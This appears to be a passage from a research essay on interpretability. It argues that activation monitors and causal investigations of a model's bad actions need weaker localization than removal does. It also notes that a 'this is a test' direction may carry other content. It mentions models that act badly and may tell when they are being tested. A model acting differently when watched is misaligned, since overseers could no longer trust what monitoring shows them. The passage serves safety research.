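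These uses require weaker localization than removal does. A monitor has to read a warning sign somewhere in the activations, even if the same information also exists elsewhere. An investigator who wants to know why a model acted badly needs an intervention that changes the action, but the change doesn't have to survive retraining. Both uses can still go wrong if the sign they rely on represents something broader than assumed, as when a direction for "this is a test" also carries the model's concern for ethics.
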